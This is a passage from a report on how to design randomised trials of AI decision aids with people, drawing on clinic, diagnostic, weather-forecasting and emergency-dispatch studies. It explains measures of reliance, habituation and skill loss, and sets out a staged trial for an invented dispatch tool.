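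Reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20 percent of cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The reviewers considered the officer's response justified in only 28 percent, so under-reliance was probably common. This trial added no incentives to use the tool. The first study combined the tool with coaching from March, but most patients' answers were missing, so the results could not show whether patients did better.

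The trial began four days after the first study ended, at nearly all the same clinics, so many officers in the control group had probably just stopped using the tool. The trial would understate the tool's benefit if those officers had learned from it, and overstate the benefit if they had come to depend on it.

### Microsoft's simulated cases

Microsoft's study of October 2026 tested a more powerful system in a less realistic setting. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that the system, MAI-DxO, simulates a panel of medical experts. It decides which questions to ask and which tests to order, and revises its diagnosis as the answers arrive. This is closer to a doctor's work than reading a complete case summary, but the study involved no real patients.

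EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83 percent of 304 complex cases from a medical journal. Physicians found it in 36 percent with textbooks and online references, and in 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80 percent and physicians scored 47 percent. An earlier account, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), reported that the system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. The ratio is 2.3 against physicians with references, which is the fairer comparison because doctors can look things up at work.

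The study compared AI alone with individual physicians alone. The reported results include no physicians working with MAI-DxO, so they cannot show uplift, reliance or complementarity. If a physician using MAI-DxO always chose either their own diagnosis or the system's, the team could be right in anywhere from 19 to 100 percent of the complex cases, depending on how the correct diagnoses overlapped and which diagnosis the physician chose in each case.

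Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. This would resemble a silent trial, as long as patients do not tell their physicians what the AI suggested. It would test the system on real patients, but still not test physicians and the AI working as a team.

### Four effects of repeated use

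A trial's result can depend on how long people have used the tool. Over time, they may learn when to trust it, start accepting its answers without checking (automation bias), or tire of its alerts and ignore them. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine, and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

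They define four effects by comparing the average result of the same decision after different histories. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the result is the accuracy of clinicians' decisions in the third month of a trial.

| History | Earlier decisions | Current decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Without the tool | Without the tool | 70% |
| First use | Without the tool | With the tool | 78% |
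| Always | With the tool | With the tool | 73% |
| Withdrawn | With the tool | Without the tool | 67% |

If Y is the average result after each history, the effects are:

Global effect: τ = Y(always) − Y(never) = 73 − 70 = +3

Immediate effect: δ = Y(first use) − Y(never) = 78 − 70 = +8

Habituation effect: Δ = Y(always) − Y(first use) = 73 − 78 = −5

Skilling effect: λ = Y(withdrawn) − Y(never) = 67 − 70 = −3

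The global effect is a clinic's gain from using the tool for every decision, and it always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect. The skilling effect measures how prior use has changed people's unaided work. Here it is negative, so clinicians have lost skill. If the tool fails, their accuracy falls from 73 to 67 percent, a drop twice as large as the gain from using it.

A trial that measured only the global effect would find a small benefit, which might lead the clinic to look for a better model. The other effects suggest that the model helps a great deal at first and that the clinic should find out why the benefit fades. Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews because the measured effects could reflect either automation bias or fatigue with alerts. When the immediate effect is negative and habituation is positive, they suggest training people on realistic cases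 before they use the tool on real ones.

The same definitions show what is missing from the first Penda study. A change in the global effect between the first period and period t has two parts:

τ(t) − τ(1) = [δ(t) − δ(1)] + Δ(t)

The first part is the change in the tool's benefit to new users, and the second is the effect of practice. The faster software and the coaching could both have increased that benefit. To separate this increase from the effect of practice, Penda would have needed some officers to start using the tool in March.

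### Why randomising each decision can mislead

Researchers could randomly choose, for each patient, whether the clinician sees the AI's advice, much as METR did with programmers' tasks. This makes the estimate of the advice's effect more precise, but earlier decisions also affect later ones.

Suppose, in the example above, that habituation and loss of skill both grow in proportion to the share of earlier decisions made with the tool. After many coin tosses, that share is about half. Accuracy is then 75.5 percent with the tool (78 − 2.5) and 68.5 percent without it (70 − 1.5).

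| Design | With the tool | Without the tool | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some clinicians always have the tool, others never do | 73% | 70% | +3 |
| A coin toss before each decision | 75.5% | 68.5% | +7 |

The coin-toss trial's estimate is more than double the true benefit because neither of its conditions matches the options the clinic is choosing between. Clinicians with the tool are less habituated to it than they would be in daily use, which adds 2.5 points to the estimate. Those without it have already lost some skill, which adds another 1.5. Collecting more decisions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

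A coin-toss trial can also understate the tool's benefit. If clinicians gradually learn when the tool is right and lose no skill, the trial gives them too little practice to show the full gain. Wang and Baiocchi prove that the estimate of the average global effect is biased whenever results steadily improve or worsen with the number of earlier assisted decisions.

Their model of automation bias shows how the design can also hide growing reliance. The chance of agreeing with the tool when its advice is visible is:

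Chance of agreement = q + a + b × S

Here q is the chance of agreeing without seeing the advice, a is the immediate effect of seeing it, and S is a running average of earlier exposure between 0 and 1. If q is 0.6, a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, agreement starts at 70 percent. It approaches 100 percent in daily use but averages about 85 percent in a coin-toss trial. Readers of the trial would conclude that clinicians still reject some bad advice, when in daily use they would eventually accept all of it.

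### The stepped double wedge

Wang and Baiocchi propose a design that measures all four effects by having people start and stop using the tool at different times. A four-month version randomly assigns clinicians to eight groups.

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | – | – | – | – |
| Starts in month 2 | – | AI | AI | AI |
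| Starts in month 3 | – | – | AI | AI |
| Starts in month 4 | – | – | – | AI |
| Stops in month 2 | AI | – | – | – |
| Stops in month 3 | AI | AI | – | – |
| Stops in month 4 | AI | AI | AI | – |

The staggered starts form one wedge in the table and the staggered stops form the other. In month 3 of the example, the group that has just started would score 78 percent and the group that has just stopped would score 67. Clinicians who have had the tool throughout, including those who will lose it in month 4, would score 73, and those who have not yet had it would score 70. Every comparison is between clinicians working in the same month, so a seasonal change in patients cannot explain the differences.

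The formal design treats each period as one decision. A clinician makes hundreds in a month, so the "first use" average would already include some habituation. Shorter periods reduce this problem but require more groups.

The design also needs many clinicians. In month 3, only four of the eight groups contribute to the global effect. A simple trial, in which half the clinicians always use the tool and half never do, would include everyone. Wang and Baiocchi therefore recommend the simple trial when there are few participants. For larger trials, they derive group sizes that minimise the worst-case error across the four effects. In a two-period trial, about 31 percent of clinicians should never have the tool, 25 percent should always have it, 25 percent should start using it in the second period and 18 percent should stop then. The "never" group is the largest because three of the four comparisons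 use it.

The design assumes that the tool does not change and that one clinician's access does not affect colleagues, which is doubtful in a shared clinic. It also assumes that the tool recommends a single decision, so the formal method does not cover AI Consult's written comments or many other uses of language models. The same changes in behaviour can still occur in those uses.

Penda may already have most of the data for a rough two-period version. It ran two studies in close succession, each assigning officers at random. If the second assignment did not depend on the first, officers who took part in both studies fall into four groups: those who had the tool in both, in neither, only in the first or only in the second. Each group would have at most about 25 officers, too few to study treatment failures. But comparing the groups' note ratings from the second study could give a first estimate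 of whether officers who lost the tool worked better or worse than those who had never had it.

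## What the cases share, and a trial design built from them

The table compares the main cases. The last column shows what happened next, which was not always because of the result.

| Case and participants | Live or replayed | Comparison | Outcome | Measure of reliance | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI weather models, 2025: forecasters and researchers | Live weather, rated afterwards | Unnamed models with one another | Most AI models above the US model, level with the European one | None | NOAA launched AI models, citing model scores |
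| WoFS, 2021: forecasters and researchers | Live | Usual guidance with and without WoFS | Higher ratings for forecasters' final outlooks with WoFS | None | A harder trial in 2022 |
| Machine-learning product, 2022: forecasters and researchers | Live | WoFS with and without the product | Better outlooks from forecasters with the product | Participants' own counts of maps viewed | Plans to improve the product |
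| Fast radar, 2015: 30 forecasters | Replayed | Updates every one, two or five minutes | 78% of tornadoes detected with the fastest updates, 62% with the slowest | None | The radar remains a candidate for the national network |
| Automated storm outlines, 2017: nine forecasters | Replayed | Software's forecasts with and without edits | Little gain beyond a wider margin | Log of edits | Newer products that supply first guesses |
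| Hurricane forecasts, 2025: national centre | Live | Official forecast and AI alone | AI better on Atlantic tracks up to four days, no better overall on strength | None | The centre added the AI to some consensus aids |
| RRFS, 2024: forecasters and researchers | Live | New storm model and old one | Higher ratings for the old model | None | Repairs, then launch in 2026 |
| AICON, 2025–26: German forecasters | Live | AI model beside the existing one | About as good, in forecasters' judgement | None | Full operation |
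| Programming, 2025: 16 developers | Their own live tasks | AI allowed and forbidden | Tasks took 19% longer with AI | Screen recordings | A second experiment, then new designs |
| Biology laboratory, 2025: 153 novices | Harmless proxy tasks | Internet with and without AI | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | AI transcripts | Proposals for regular repeats |
| Amazon's misuse study: 527 people | Written plans only | Model and internet alone | Material uplift for radiological plans | Change between a first plan and its revision | Amazon retrained the model |
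| Penda clinics, first study, 2025: 106 officers | Live patients | Alerts shown and hidden | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | Alerts left unresolved in both groups | A trial of patients' health |
| Penda clinics, second trial, 2025: 103 officers | Live patients | With and without the tool | No significant change in treatment failures | Responses to 1,000 alerts | The benefit to patients is still uncertain |
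| Microsoft's diagnostic system, 2026: physicians | Simulated cases | AI alone and physicians alone | 83% right against 36% on hard cases | None | A planned study with patients |

The weather services in the table relied on model scores and forecasters' opinions when they decided to launch their models, rather than on a comparison of people with and without the tool. Amazon, by contrast, had decided beforehand how much uplift would be too much, so it acted directly on its result.

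### Quick answers and standing facilities

Forecasters make many decisions and usually learn within hours or days whether they were right. Penda's researchers had to wait two weeks to learn each patient's outcome. Researchers who study misuse score harmless substitutes because they hope the outcome that concerns them never happens. Quick feedback makes a trial cheaper and lets participants learn when to distrust a tool.

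The Hazardous Weather Testbed also has its rooms, software and staff in place every spring, so developers can fix a fault and try again the next year. Most uplift studies have to set all of this up from scratch. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running such studies, and ten had worked on only one. One interviewee said that reviewers may ask for results with a newer model, which would mean recruiting a new group of participants.

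The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and covered 16 studies, all but one randomised. Sample sizes ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Three studies will probably never be made public, for commercial or security reasons. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the findings may miss problems that these companies face in their own trials.

Paskov and colleagues sort the difficulties into nine groups. One, which they consider specific to language models, is that the model may change without notice during the study. An interviewee preparing a cybersecurity study found that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. A testbed can avoid this if the developers run the tool themselves and freeze it for a few weeks.

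Keeping the control group from using the tool is also easier in a testbed, but forecasters still know whether they have it, which may affect how hard they work.

Participants' inexperience with AI is another shared problem. An interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in a complete novice, and perhaps much more in the same person after six months of learning to use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that, according to practitioners, participants often use AI less than researchers expect, and sometimes too much. Testbed participants know their own jobs well, but many have only a few days with the tool.

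### Testbeds against the 33 guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives a standard for judging these trials. Its five principles cover whether a study measures what it is meant to measure, whether the AI caused the difference, to whom the result applies, whether the statistics support it, and whether outsiders can check the work. The paper bases 33 guidelines on these principles, and the table compares some of them with testbed practice.

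| Guideline | Testbed practice |
|---|---|
| Define the population and recruit people who represent it | Mostly met: working forecasters take part, but they are volunteers |
| Study how the tool changes decisions, not only results | Met: interviews, screen recordings and focus groups |
| Give both groups the same interface apart from the AI | Missed in 2021, when the groups used different viewers |
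| Record who used the tool | Uneven: logs in some trials, participants' memory in 2022 |
| Hide the groups from the people who judge the results | Met for AI models in 2025, probably missed for outlooks in 2021 and 2022 |
| Name one main outcome and the analysis in advance | Partly met: plans describe the activities, but the results rest on several scores |
| Allow for decisions that resemble one another | Missed in 2021 and 2022, when the tests treated every rating as independent |
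| Look for harms such as over-reliance and loss of skill | Mostly missed |

Better documentation would be an easy improvement. Gallo and colleagues describe five rating categories for the 2021 outlooks, whereas the Developmental Testbed Center's *Bridges to Operations* gives a scale of 1 to 10. A registered protocol would show which is right.

A harder guideline to meet is that researchers making a new claim about AI should require a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Keeping the same 80 percent chance of detecting an effect then takes about 70 percent more data. The stricter threshold suits findings that other researchers will build on. A service that can switch a tool off the next day can reasonably accept weaker evidence of benefit, as long as it has good evidence that the tool does no serious harm.

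The framework also includes a template sentence for reporting a result, which states who had access to what, compared with what, over which period, and how much changed. Written this way, the result of the trial by Flora and colleagues would be that a few days' access to the product and its graphics improved one-hour outlooks by volunteer forecasters, compared with WoFS alone, during one spring. This claim is much narrower than saying that the product improves storm forecasts. Nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow the whole framework are more reliable.

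### Two trials with real dispatchers

Emergency dispatch, like forecasting, suits testing because dispatchers make many decisions in a shift and an ambulance crew soon finds out how ill the patient is. Even so, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) found only two randomised trials among 18 studies, and those two showed no consistent improvement.

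In Copenhagen, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a model that listened to calls and warned of possible cardiac arrests (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*). Across all the calls it processed, the model detected 85.0 percent of arrests and dispatchers detected 77.5 percent. But when the researchers randomly showed or hid the model's alerts, dispatchers recognised 93.1 percent of arrests with the alert and 90.5 percent without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

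Even without the model, dispatchers would have recognised most of the arrests it flagged. The researchers had planned their sample for a rise of ten percentage points, the gap between the model and dispatchers in an earlier study. A rise that large was impossible from a baseline of 90.5 percent. More than four in five alerts were also false, which gave dispatchers good reason to hesitate.

*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports the other trial, which ran at two Swedish centres. When several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance, the dispatcher pressed a button, and the software randomly showed or hid which patient the model rated most at risk. A decision counted as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient whose vital signs later gave the worst score, with ties also counted as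 correct.

| Who chose | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the advice | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the advice | 68.3% |
| Always following the model | 72.2% |

The advice helped, but the team did worse than the model would have done alone, so there was no complementarity. Hiding the advice also allowed a clean measure of reliance. Dispatchers chose the model's patient in 54.0 percent of cases without the advice and 80.9 percent with it. If the advice never led anyone to reject the model's choice, it changed about 58 percent of the decisions that would otherwise have differed from the model's.

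The evidence of benefit is fragile (p = 0.047). The researchers stopped at 1,245 cases instead of 1,500 so that the trial could go into a doctoral thesis. Spangler and colleagues warn that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs can change whether the result is significant. Some dispatchers also seem to have pressed the button again when the advice was hidden. The researchers discarded 350 comparisons because no ambulance left before the next attempt, and 200 of these had started in the control group.

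### A staged trial for an invented tool

Suppose a company offers a tool that follows each emergency call and recommends either an urgent response, with lights and sirens, or a standard one. It advises only on calls that will get an ambulance either way, so a crew examines every patient. Doctors define "urgent" before the trial. Assessors then apply that definition to the crew's findings without knowing whether the dispatcher saw any advice. The limits in the table are examples, and a real service would set its own before seeing any results.

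| Stage | Comparison | Reliance data | Stop or repair if | Advance if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Tool alone and dispatchers alone, on the same live calls | Agreement with advice that nobody sees | Only the tool catches fewer than 5% of urgent calls, or it often fails | It catches at least 5%, and the fleet can absorb its false alarms |
| Replay | Recorded calls with and without the tool | Errors with right and wrong advice; some first judgements | Wrong advice raises the error rate by 20 points or more | It stays below that limit, and dispatchers catch more urgent calls with the tool |
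| Live trial with staggered access | Centres with and without the tool in the same month | Agreement when advice is visible, minus agreement when hidden | Monitors find more missed urgent calls | The estimated gain is at least two points, and the data rule out a loss of more than one |
| Limited launch | New versions and the current one; occasional shifts without the tool | Agreement over time; first judgements on random shifts | Unaided performance falls below its level before the trial | Results stay within the limits for six months |

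### Silent run

The organisers should watch dispatchers work before installing anything. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026) reports such a study at a critical-care desk. The study identified three key steps, but calls moved between them in complex ways. Advice that appears at the wrong step may come after the dispatcher has decided.

The silent run then shows how much the tool could help. Suppose it covers 1,000 calls that turn out to be urgent.

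| | Tool says urgent | Tool says standard |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher says urgent | 760 | 40 |
| Dispatcher says standard | 90 | 110 |

The dispatchers catch 800 of these calls and the tool 850. With perfect reliance, the team would catch 890. If dispatchers accept the tool's advice in 60 percent of the 90 calls that only it catches, they gain 54. If they also miss 10 of the 40 calls that only they catch because they follow the tool's advice, the team catches 844. The organisers should therefore plan the live trial for a gain of about four points, not the nine that perfect reliance would bring.

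The run must also cover busy periods and breakdowns. In Copenhagen, the model processed only 75 percent of calls because of downtime. Every live stage will still have one bias. Patients who wait longer may be sicker when the crew arrives, so the dispatcher's decision can affect the measurement used to judge it.

### Replay and the number of decisions

In the replay, dispatchers hear recorded calls at their original pace. Suppose 16 dispatchers handle ten calls each. This gives 160 decisions, but some dispatchers are better than others, so decisions by the same person tend to resemble each other. The within-person correlation, ρ, measures this. It is 0 if a person's decisions are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if each person is either always right or always wrong. With m decisions per person:

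Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 160 decisions carry as much information as 160/2.8, or about 57, independent ones. If half the decisions are correct, the margin of error on that share is 13 percentage points, compared with 8 for 160 independent decisions.

More decisions from the same people help little. If the 16 dispatchers took 100 calls each, their 1,600 decisions would be equivalent to only 77 independent ones, and no number of calls could bring that total above 16/0.2 = 80. Tripling the number of dispatchers to 48, with ten calls each, would raise the total to 171.

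So far, each dispatcher has had different calls. If all 16 hear the same ten, their decisions also resemble each other because a confusing call is confusing for everyone. With k people deciding on each call:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ(person) + (k − 1) × ρ(call)

If both correlations are 0.2, this is 1 + 1.8 + 3.0 = 5.8, and the 160 decisions give about as much information as 28 independent ones. Weather trials have the same problem when many people forecast or rate the same storms. Adding people does not solve it, because ten calls still provide only ten examples of the tool's advice.

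These figures apply to the average of one group. In a comparison, organisers can cancel out much of the variation by having each dispatcher work both with and without the tool, and by using each call in both conditions. The trial still needs many calls because the amount the tool helps will vary, as it may be right about one call and wrong about the next.

A better replay would use 40 dispatchers and 200 calls, with 20 calls per dispatcher. Four dispatchers would hear each call, two with the tool and two without. Fifty of the calls would be ones the tool got wrong in the silent run, and the rest would be a random sample. Including more wrong advice than that might make participants trust the tool less than they would at work.

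On those 50 calls, the organisers compare the errors of dispatchers who saw the wrong advice with those of dispatchers who did not. This measures over-reliance without asking anyone to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. With 100 decisions on each side, the difference has a margin of error of at least 13 points. The replay can therefore detect serious but not mild over-reliance, which is why the limit in the table is as high as 20 points.

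Both groups should get the same general training and use the same screen, with the advice panel left blank for the control group. If too many dispatchers follow wrong advice, the developers can change the display and run the replay again with new participants, without having put a patient at risk.

### Live trial with staggered access

The two real trials randomised individual calls or groups of waiting patients. For the invented tool, the organisers should instead randomise whole centres, because dispatchers who see the advice on half their calls never experience normal use. Wang and Baiocchi also warn that people may influence colleagues or compete for the same resources. Dispatchers do both, and an ambulance sent to one caller is unavailable to the next.

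This requires a much larger trial. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 80 to 84 percent of urgent calls recognised, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a trial needs about 1,450 independent urgent calls in each group. Suppose each centre handles 500 urgent calls during the trial, and the correlation between calls at the same centre is only 0.01. The design effect is then 1 + 499 × 0.01, or about 6, so each group needs nearly 8,700 calls from 18 centres.

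Staggered access can reduce that number, because each centre also provides a comparison with its own earlier months. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called phased launches an underused source of evidence, since companies often cannot supply everyone at once anyway. The organisers should draw the starting dates by lot so that they do not depend on which centres are keenest or best staffed.

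Some centres should also lose the tool before the trial ends, so that the organisers can see how well dispatchers work without it once they are used to it. In all centres without access, the software keeps recording its advice but doesn't show it to dispatchers. The organisers can measure reliance, as in Sweden, by subtracting the rate of agreement with hidden advice from the rate of agreement with visible advice. They should calculate this separately for right and wrong advice. They should also simulate the whole design with data from the silent run to find out how many centres they need.

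The developers do not change the tool during the trial. A monitoring group with no developers on it checks the results every month against limits set in advance. These limits must account for the repeated checks. Dispatchers cannot trigger their own assignment to a group, so they cannot repeat it to get the group they prefer.

### Limited launch

If the live trial succeeds, the service first launches the tool in a few centres that can still work without it. On randomly chosen shifts, dispatchers record a first judgement before seeing the tool's advice. On a few other shifts, they work without the tool, which tests their unaided skill and gives them practice in case it breaks down.

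Each major update goes through a short silent run and a replay that includes the calls on which the old version misled people. After that, it is useful to compare dispatchers using the new version with dispatchers using the current one. *Cyborg evals* proposes the same kind of comparison for AI-assisted programmers, many of whom no longer want to work without AI. A series of such comparisons could still miss a slow decline in unaided skill, so the service should keep the tool-free shifts for as long as dispatchers might have to work without the tool.
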